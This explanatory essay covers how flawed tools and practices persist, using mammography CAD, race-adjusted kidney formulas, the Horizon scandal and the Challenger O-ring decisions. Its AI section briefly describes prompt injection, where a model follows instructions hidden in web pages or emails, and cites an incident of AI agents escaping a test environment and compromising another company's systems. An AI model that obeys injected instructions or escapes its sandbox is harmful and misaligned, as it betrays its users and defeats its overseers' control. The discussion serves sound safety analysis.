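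Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence for a much faster rival keyboard was weak. If QWERTY is about as good as the alternatives, its survival has done typists very little harm. The same objection applies to AI tools, since a practice can last for decades simply because it works. To show that an organisation is stuck with a bad practice, a critic needs evidence that something better was available and that the burden of switching kept people from adopting it.

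### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist normally reads the image first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the early studies supporting computer-aided detection (CAD) took place in laboratories and measured how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms. CAD was accepted on the assumption that this ability would help radiologists find more cancers in ordinary screening.

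Selected mammograms are a poor guide to screening because a much higher proportion of them show cancer. In UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit*, the radiologist Christoph Lee gives the example of a test set with 240 cases, of which 100 might be cancers. In real screening, about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If a reader had 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 86% of the women flagged in the test set would have cancer, compared with about 4% of those flagged in real screening. This is the same kind of fall as in the invented alert's predictive value, but much larger.

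CAD spread slowly until Medicare, the public insurer for Americans aged 65 and over, began paying more for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, attribute the higher payment to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms at the existing low rates.

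The timing suggests that payment mattered a great deal, but clinics were also replacing film with digital equipment in these years, which made CAD easier to add. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019), gives several estimates of the growth in CAD use, all of which show a steep rise. In one Medicare sample, use rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. Another estimate put it at only 33.1% in 2008–2009, so the figures depend on whom the researchers counted.

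### The findings against it

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics appeared in April 2007. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes the study, in which researchers followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had biopsies, but early detection did not clearly improve. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

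Supporters of CAD could fairly criticize the study. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. The rise in sensitivity at the seven facilities, from 80.4% to 84.0%, could have been chance or a real benefit too small for the study to confirm. The radiologists were also new to the software, and most of the mammograms were on film.

The dates fit Collingridge's dilemma closely. The mammograms were from 1998 to 2002, when few clinics had CAD and most could easily have done without it. The researchers needed time to find out which women developed cancer and to analyse the results. By the time they published, CAD use in the Medicare sample had passed 60%.

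Lehman and colleagues answered many of the objections with a much larger study. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms, taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. They then used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
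| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Supporters had hoped that CAD would raise detection by as much as 20%. After adjusting for differences between the women, Lehman and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a cancer with CAD were 0.99 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.15). The interval excludes a 20% gain. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with CAD doesn't explain the result.

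The evidence that CAD made radiologists worse is less secure. It comes mainly from the 107 radiologists who read examinations both with and without CAD. Half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations, which left relatively few cancers for the comparison. The radiologists may also have used CAD for the more difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, though it would fit the evidence that readers tend to overlook cancers the software hasn't marked.

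CAD helped radiologists find slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.9 without it). These are abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and only some would ever become dangerous. Doctors who thought it was important to find these cells had some reason to value CAD.

### Why clinics kept using it

*Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) tested whether clinics stopped using computer-aided detection (CAD) after the negative findings. The researchers expected use to fall. They drew random samples of 400 mammography facilities and asked those with digital equipment whether they used CAD. The share that did was 91.4% in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

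The samples behind those percentages contained 140 digital facilities in 2008 and 388 in 2016, and the number using CAD with digital equipment rose from 128 to 358. Clinics therefore kept acquiring CAD for their new digital machines years after the 2007 study, rather than just failing to remove old software. But the final survey began only about six months after Lehman and colleagues published their results, so it provides almost no evidence of how clinics responded to them.

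Clinics had a financial reason to keep using CAD. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination for it, and many private insurers paid more than $20. At those rates, a hypothetical clinic that screened 10,000 women a year, half covered by Medicare and half by private insurers, would earn about $135,000 a year from CAD. If the clinic dropped CAD, it would lose that income immediately, while its software contract might still have years to run. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

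Staffing reinforced the habit of using computer-aided detection (CAD). In a survey of 257 American radiologists described by Masud and colleagues, 74% thought that having a second radiologist read each mammogram improved cancer detection, while 55% thought that CAD did. Yet 72% did not use a second reader for screening. Insurers paid extra for CAD but not for a second radiologist, so many clinics bought CAD even though their own doctors thought it less effective.

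The same survey suggests that cost doesn't explain everything. More than half of these radiologists believed that CAD helped, and some published studies supported this belief. Those radiologists kept the assumption because they thought it was right, not because they had forgotten it or because it was too expensive to reverse.

In Britain, by contrast, two people already read each mammogram, so *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial of 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. A later review found that the two methods had similar sensitivity but that CAD led to more recalls. An economic analysis of the British trial estimated that replacing the second reader with CAD would cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women in busy units and £590 in quiet ones, because training, equipment and further tests cost more than the reading time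 saved. British screening kept its two readers. Each country's existing arrangements strongly affected whether CAD looked worth buying, as path dependence predicts.

American law and billing rules made CAD harder to single out. Congress had required Medicare to cover it, so officials could not stop paying for it just because they had read the studies. In 2015 Joshua Fenton, who had led the 2007 study, called for an end to that coverage in a commentary, adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. Instead, the American Medical Association, which maintains the country's billing codes, merged mammography and CAD into single codes for 2017. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) explained that CAD was now typically performed with mammography and that the new codes reflected "the current standard of care". CAD was being treated as standard because it was widely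 used, more than a year after the study of 271 radiologists had found no benefit.

According to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017), Medicare postponed the new codes until January 2018 because its claims system could not yet process them. It used its own older codes in the meantime.

The merged billing codes cover mammography "including CAD when performed" (MLN Matters, *Replacement of Mammography HCPCS Codes, Waiver of Coinsurance and Deductible*, 2017), so a clinic no longer earns more from Medicare by using CAD. But the merger also means that a bill no longer shows whether the radiologist used CAD. This made it harder for researchers, who had relied on Medicare claims, to follow CAD's spread and effects.

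People repeatedly evaluated CAD and published their findings, so a lack of studies can't explain why it stayed in use. Doing without it was also cheaper and needed no new invention, which makes CAD a stronger example of a fixed procedure than the QWERTY keyboard.

### How current AI for mammography differs

Older CAD looked for features its designers had chosen, such as certain shapes and specks of calcium. Current systems use deep learning, which means they learn which features matter by training on large numbers of past mammograms. Many also give each examination an overall risk score, which a screening programme can use to decide how many radiologists should read the examination.

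*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) cited a review that had found no prospective studies of AI's accuracy in screening practice. There is now much better evidence from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI chose between one reader and two and marked suspicious areas for them. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

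A screening programme can find more cancers without helping women if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The MASAI researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often more aggressive. In results published in January 2026, they reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. In Germany, the PRAIM study of about 463,000 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

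CAD's failure therefore doesn't justify dismissing current AI. But both studies took place in programmes with two readers, and most American clinics use one, so the results don't show how much AI would add there. Lee also points out that an algorithm's provider may replace it before researchers finish a five-year test.

The Swedish procedure could also be harder to reverse than CAD was. An American clinic that switched CAD off still had a radiologist reading every mammogram. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year with two readers needs 200,000 readings, and a 44% cut would leave 112,000. If managers reduced the number of radiologists to match and the AI later got worse, they would have to find people to do 88,000 more readings a year, and training a radiologist takes years. A programme could make the change easier to reverse by reducing its staff slowly, or by continuing to have two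 people read a random sample.

### The race adjustment in kidney formulas

The next example is a formula that a doctor could work out on a calculator, not an AI tool. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Measuring kidney function directly is slow and awkward, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly 90 or more in a healthy young adult.

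In 1999 researchers published an equation for estimating kidney function, based on 1,628 people in an American study of kidney disease. Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than white participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The researchers included a multiplier for Black patients, about 1.2 in the version that became common, and suggested that differences in muscle mass might explain the gap. A 2009 successor used 1.159. Both multipliers described an average difference between groups in particular studies, and there was little direct evidence for the muscle mass explanation.

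Laboratories then built the equations into their software. Many printed two results on every report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Doctors used these results to diagnose kidney disease, choose drug doses and refer patients to specialists. American transplant rules let adults start building up waiting time once their eGFR was 20 or lower or they started dialysis.

At that point a multiplier from a research paper affected who got a kidney. With the 2009 equation, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 had a reported eGFR of 20.9 and could not start accruing waiting time for a transplant. The unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 first. For a patient losing 3 points a year, waiting time started about 11 months later than it would have with the unadjusted estimate.

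The race adjustment was printed on the report, so doctors almost certainly knew about it, but people had largely lost sight of how weak the explanation for it was. Simply removing the multiplier would also have caused problems. The old equation would then have underestimated many Black patients' kidney function, which could have led doctors to withhold useful drugs or turn down healthy kidney donors. In 2021 researchers published a new equation fitted without race, and a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended it. The new equation is a compromise, since on average it somewhat underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others.

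Installing the new equation did not restore the waiting time patients had lost under the old one. In 2022 the national transplant network barred the race adjustment from its listing rules. From January 2023 it required hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier, and to apply for the missing time. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,000 people had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. Hospitals could make this correction because they still had old creatinine results to which they could apply the new equation, but it came too late for patients who had died while waiting.

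### The presumption that computers work

An assumption can also become fixed in law. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was burdensome and served little purpose. For a simple device, the presumption saves time and rarely causes injustice.

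The Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches at about the same time. Horizon wasn't AI either. When it showed money missing, the Post Office often held the branch manager responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

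A defendant could in principle challenge the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error logs, and a branch manager could not easily know what to ask for. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it should have disclosed. The presumption made those failures more damaging, because a court would normally treat the figures as reliable unless there was evidence of a fault.

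Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. Restoring the old rule for all computer evidence could again require prosecutors to prove that every breathalyser and phone was working. The ministry therefore suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from routine digital records such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

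## When tolerated warning signs become the accepted standard

American clinics kept computer-aided detection partly because dropping it would have cost them money. People can also keep a faulty tool because they have come to see its faults as normal. Suppose the invented hospital had kept measuring its alert's sensitivity every year, with a rule that it must investigate any fall of more than 5 percentage points. Sensitivity drops from 80% in the pilot to 76%, then 72%, then 68%. If the committee compares each result with the previous year's, the fall is always 4 points and the rule never applies, although the alert now misses 32 deteriorating patients in 100 instead of 20. Comparing each result with the pilot's would have led to an investigation in the second year.

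A committee that comes to accept such a decline because no disaster has followed is normalising deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault that engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

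### The O-ring decisions

The company Morton Thiokol built each shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what NASA and Thiokol did as tests and flights proved them wrong.

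| Date | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol expected no serious problem |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | NASA left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not work once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
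| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two more rings on one flight | Thiokol calculated that at most 0.090 inches could erode. A ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, so flights continued |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, gas had passed a main ring and heated its backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, and a manager waived it for every later flight |
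| January 1986 | The problem was still unsolved | Staff marked it as closed five days before Challenger's launch, by mistake according to the managers |

In *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan stresses the importance of the first decision to carry on, because it becomes a precedent. After 1981, engineers spent less effort on why gas reached the rings at all and more on how much damage a ring could survive. The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches then looked like a safety margin, though it was only about 5%.

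In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected this kind of reasoning. NASA officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

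The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. The project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a weak leak test had failed to show that this ring could not seal. NASA therefore tested later nozzle joints at a higher pressure. This was a reasoned response, but higher pressures also tended to blow holes in the putty protecting the rings, which let more gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

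Vaughan argues that competent people accepted the booster damage because of how the evidence reached them. A flight with damage was often followed by one with none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The damage in January 1985 followed record cold, which seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that it seemed normal for the booster. NASA also had a schedule to keep and depended on Congress for money. It halted flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones.

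Senior officials depended on the booster team's analysis, so reviewers at each level tended to accept the conclusion of the level below. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

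On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice. The managers who discussed temperature had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage had occurred on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, colder than on any of those flights.

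### Embedding, rule-breaking and drift

A tool can become embedded in routine work without any departure from a standard. If the hypothetical alert still catches 80% of deteriorating patients, nurses can take it entirely for granted without normalising any deviance. Normalising deviance also differs from individual nurses checking less, because it changes what the organisation treats as acceptable.

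*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts normalisation with the "amoral calculator" explanation of accidents, in which people knowingly break rules because they expect to gain from it. A hospital manager might, for example, skip a required test to save money, then backdate the form. NASA's managers instead issued their waivers through official channels, and Vaughan found that following the rules convinced staff that they had done everything possible for safety. Punishment is a poor remedy when people believe they are complying. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early, but the same pattern developed before Columbia.

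In *Friendly Fire*, Snook introduced the term practical drift for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The U.S. Army's *Practical drift and logistics policy* explains that the original order had clear rules for coordinating aircraft, but that successive units made dozens of local adjustments to them.

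Practical drift could also happen at the invented hospital, even without a warning sign for people to accept. Its policy might require nurses to phone a doctor after every alert. One ward might switch to text messages, and another might wait for a second alert before calling. Both arrangements would work until a doctor who covers both wards assumed that no call meant no alert.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses a broader term, drift into failure, for a series of small decisions, each reasonable under the pressures of the time, that together move an organisation towards an accident. *Drifting into failure* (2014) describes a period in which risk gradually increases and people mostly fail to recognise it. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker considers drift a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, where systems are otherwise very safe. The hospital drifts when it ends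 the senior nurse's night round and then extends the alert to surgical wards. Neither decision needs to breach a standard, but together they leave more patients dependent on a tool that suits them less well.

### Applying the idea to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on these models' outputs, especially where the models can take actions. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. A company might at first have staff approve every message an AI assistant sends, then drop the approvals after six months without an incident, although the assistant is as easy to trick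 as before.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's claim that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Attackers choose when to act, so six months without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried.

Rehberger's essay is an argument by analogy, so it can't show how many companies have relaxed their checks for this reason. Some may have had better reasons. Anthropic, for instance, had its own test results to cite when it replaced most manual approvals in its coding agent. Such a change normalises deviance if the company has no evidence that the replacement works beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

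Barkett and colleagues make a more detailed case about the companies that build the most advanced models. They identify four mechanisms, drawing on earlier research and on the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

The first mechanism is production pressure. Competition makes safety work look like a source of delay, until staff who want to postpone a release have to prove that the release is dangerous. The second, which Barkett and colleagues call false assurance from prior success, is that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next. The third is structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, and the people who find a problem may have no authority over the release. Finally,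 independent oversight erodes. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator.

The Boeing example also shows that normalisation can be hard to separate from deception, because an organisation can normalise some risks while its employees conceal others. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about the software involved in the crashes, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

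Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and compromised another company's working systems, as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The incident was a warning sign, but it would be evidence of normalisation only if OpenAI then treated such escapes as acceptable. OpenAI published a report on this one, which suggests that it did not.

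Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest testing this with the companies' published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings. If they are normalising deviance, the policies should become more permissive, and changes should follow competitive events such as a rival's release. The test seems a sensible start, but both kinds of event now happen so often that almost any revision will closely follow one of each, so researchers would also need the companies' internal reasons for each change.

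### What a record without failures can show

A run of successes is real evidence, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a tool fails in a proportion p of its uses, and that staff have checked n independent uses and found no failures. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this probability to 5%:

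(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. With 300 checked uses, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate above 1% would produce no failures in 300 uses less than one time in 20.

The formula counts only checked uses. If staff used the tool 300 times but checked only 30 of those uses, the bound is about 10%, even though a manager could truthfully report 300 uses and no known failures. The formula also assumes that checks detect every failure. If they detect only half, the bound doubles.

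| Uses | Uses checked | Failures that a check detects | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | All | about 1% |
| 300 | 300 | Half | about 2% |
| 300 | 30 | All | about 10% |
| 300 | 30 | Half | about 20% |

In the invented pilot, 20 of the 830 patients without an alert deteriorated, or 2.4%. If the alert still performs exactly as it did then, an analyst who follows up a random 30 patients without an alert has a 48% chance of finding no missed cases. With 300 patients, the analyst should expect about seven missed cases, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 1,000. So if the hospital reports no missed cases among 300 such patients, the most likely explanation is that nobody followed them up.

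The calculation depends on other assumptions too:

- **Independence.** A faulty software update could make the alert miss many patients at once, so 300 uses in a single week are weaker evidence than 300 spread over a year.
- **Random selection.** If nurses follow up only the patients who looked well, they will find too few misses.
- **Stable conditions.** The bound describes past conditions, and future uses have to resemble them. No earlier shuttle had flown with joints anywhere near as cold as 31°F. An attacker breaks this assumption deliberately, by looking for the inputs that make a model fail.

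Before Challenger, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the risk of loss per flight. Feynman found that working engineers put this risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the engineers' rate, there would still be a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the flights gave managers almost no reason to prefer their own figure. Supporting the managers' figure from experience alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

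Feynman pointed out that near failures can show much sooner than disasters do that a risk isn't tiny. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had found damaged O-rings without losing a shuttle. An organisation that records only disasters discards most of this early evidence.

### Looking only at disasters

Vaughan and Barkett's team both started with accidents and worked backwards. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, warns that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes, in which case finding them before an accident explains very little. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hospitals tolerate a known fault in an AI tool, and ten of the 1,000 have a disaster. Even if the faults were unrelated to the disasters, an investigator would expect to find a tolerated fault at nine of the ten. The managers who looked only at flights with damaged rings made the same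 kind of mistake.

Barkett and colleagues answer that their cases show how normalisation works, not how often it ends in failure. That is fair, but it means nobody can use the cases to estimate the danger to a hospital or AI company that tolerates a warning today. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more likely that the process is common, but it still lacks a comparison with organisations that tolerated similar warnings and came to no harm.

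The Columbia disaster partly tests Vaughan's theory, because it happened after she had published it. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had treated foam loss much as it had treated O-ring damage. Engineers added each worse incident to their record of what the shuttle could survive, which the board compared to "an elastic waistband". The test was not independent, however, because the disaster happened at the same agency and Vaughan worked on the board's investigation.

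People who know about an accident can easily pick out the warnings that preceded it. Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff assessed one launch at a time and thought each decision was sound.

Documents from the time partly answer this objection for Challenger. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a joint failure could kill people. The board found no similar record of growing concern about foam, so hindsight is a more serious problem for the Columbia case.

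### When departing from the rule is right

Some departures from procedure make work safer. Dekker describes the 1998 crash of an airliner near Halifax, Canada, after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists, and all 229 people on board died. Nobody could be sure that a faster descent would have saved them, which made the choice hard. Dekker concludes that people can fail by sticking to a procedure or by adapting it badly, and that pressing them to comply may only replace the second kind of failure with the first.

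A hospital might likewise be right to accept a lower sensitivity than in the pilot. Suppose nurses can't answer 170 alerts for every 1,000 patients, and a higher threshold would produce 110 alerts and catch 74 deteriorating patients instead of 80. If nurses then respond faster, more patients may benefit. The committee would have a good reason to change its standard if it had measured response times and outcomes. But it would be normalising deviance if it changed the standard only because sensitivity had already fallen to 74% and nobody had complained.

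A new technology may have no settled standard to depart from. Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI, current industry practice becomes the baseline, so a practice that would look deviant in an older industry becomes the standard. This is plausible, but it leaves critics free to choose their own strict standard and accuse everyone else of deviating from it. It is fairer to compare an organisation's practice with its own earlier commitments, such as the hospital's pilot results or an AI company's first published safety policy. The original commitment may have been mistaken, but critics can at least ask the organisation what evidence led it to change.

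### High-reliability organisations

A high-reliability organisation is a group that does dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as the crew of a naval aircraft carrier. According to Dekker, these organisations closely study the gap between procedure and practice, and they plan on the assumption that something will surprise them. Strict obedience to written rules can't explain their safety, because research cited by Dekker found that carrier crews had written down little of how they worked.

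NASA often treated a shuttle's safe return as evidence that the damage had been acceptable. A high-reliability organisation would investigate the damage even after a safe return. Similarly, the invented hospital would investigate why the alert missed a patient whom a passing nurse happened to save. Without that investigation, staff would probably remember the case as a success.

Researchers picked these organisations for their good safety records, so the evidence has the opposite bias to studies of disasters. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered accidents. Carriers may also owe their safety to constant training or generous staffing. Vaughan notes that little is known about organisations that began to normalise deviance and then reversed course. Those cases could show more directly which habits help.

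More meetings would probably not have been enough at NASA. It already held a formal, adversarial Flight Readiness Review, open to all, before every launch, but the reviewers relied on the booster team for their information. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and an outside safety panel visited infrequently. If the same happened at the hospital, a committee could review the alert every quarter using only the provider's figures and never see how many patients the alert missed.

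## Who is accountable after acceptance, and what the law requires

The invented hospital's committee could review its alert every quarter without anyone being accountable for it. Accountability is a named party's duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This definition follows the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament.

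The pilot met this definition fairly well. The analyst and the provider's engineer had to explain the results to the committee, and the committee could have rejected the alert. Four years later, if the medical director asks why nobody has measured the alert's sensitivity since the pilot, no particular person has to answer. A patient's family could still sue the hospital, but only after the patient had been harmed and the family had found out that the alert had failed.

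### When the project team leaves

Informal checks are reasonable in a pilot, when a senior person can look at the outputs and fix problems as they come up. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an essay from the London School of Innovation (LSI), warns that when tools have become part of operations but staff still manage them as experiments, the organisation has "production risk with pilot-grade accountability". LSI suggests that a project team should hand over to a permanent owner once a failure could cause serious financial loss or sustained harm to customers, or would have to be reported to a regulator. By that standard, the hospital's alert needed a permanent owner before it reached every ward. When it did reach every ward, the project closed and a help desk took over.

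LSI also recommends giving responsibility for a tool to named people rather than committees. Someone should answer for its results, its risks, the quality of its data and the response to incidents, and someone should have the authority to pause it. This last role is easy to overlook. The hospital's IT staff can switch the alert off but lack the clinical authority to do so, and the medical director, who has that authority, might not hear of a fault for weeks.

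The essay gives no figures on how often ownership lapses. It may be fairly common, since Huang and colleagues found that about one in six American hospitals with predictive models in 2024 were unsure who had developed them.

### What the provider knows and what the deployer knows

Even a hospital with a named owner may struggle to explain a fall in sensitivity. The hospital knows what happened to its patients and how nurses use the alert, but the owner also needs the provider to explain how it built the model and what each update changed. The provider may treat the model's design as a trade secret, and privacy rules may prevent the hospital from sharing patient records. Each side can also plausibly blame the other, since the fall could come from the new surgical wards or from the last update.

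Some deployers assume that the provider is solely responsible. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps organisations prepare for the European Union's AI Act calls "That is the vendor's job" a common misconception. AI agents involve even more parties. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on a conference in Singapore, say that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them alone can make an agent reliable.

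South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality because it had never checked, directly or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court thought it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but held that the force could not pass its own duty to the manufacturer.

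The court did not find that the software was biased. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of facial recognition software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At the stricter settings tested, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. A deployer can therefore test a tool for some faults without seeing the provider's data.

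### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure is often the easiest to blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect a system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

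In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American crash investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about automation complacency. Only the operator was criminally punished, although Uber's decisions had left one person watching a car for hours.

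If the invented alert missed a patient, an investigator would find a nurse's name on the chart and perhaps a four-hour gap between checks. The managers who cancelled the senior nurse's night round would be harder to connect to the case, because they made that decision years earlier. A policy that "the nurse always makes the final decision" could make this worse, because it would put the nurse's responsibility in writing without giving the nurse more time, information or authority to disagree with the alert.

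### How an approval can outlast a tool's role

Function creep is the gradual extension of a tool to uses nobody approved. For example, bed managers at the hospital might notice that patients without an alert rarely deteriorate, and start moving some of them to wards with fewer nurses. In the pilot, 20 of every 830 patients without an alert deteriorated. At that rate, moving half of the 830 without considering any other sign of risk would put about 10 patients who were going to deteriorate on wards with fewer nurses.

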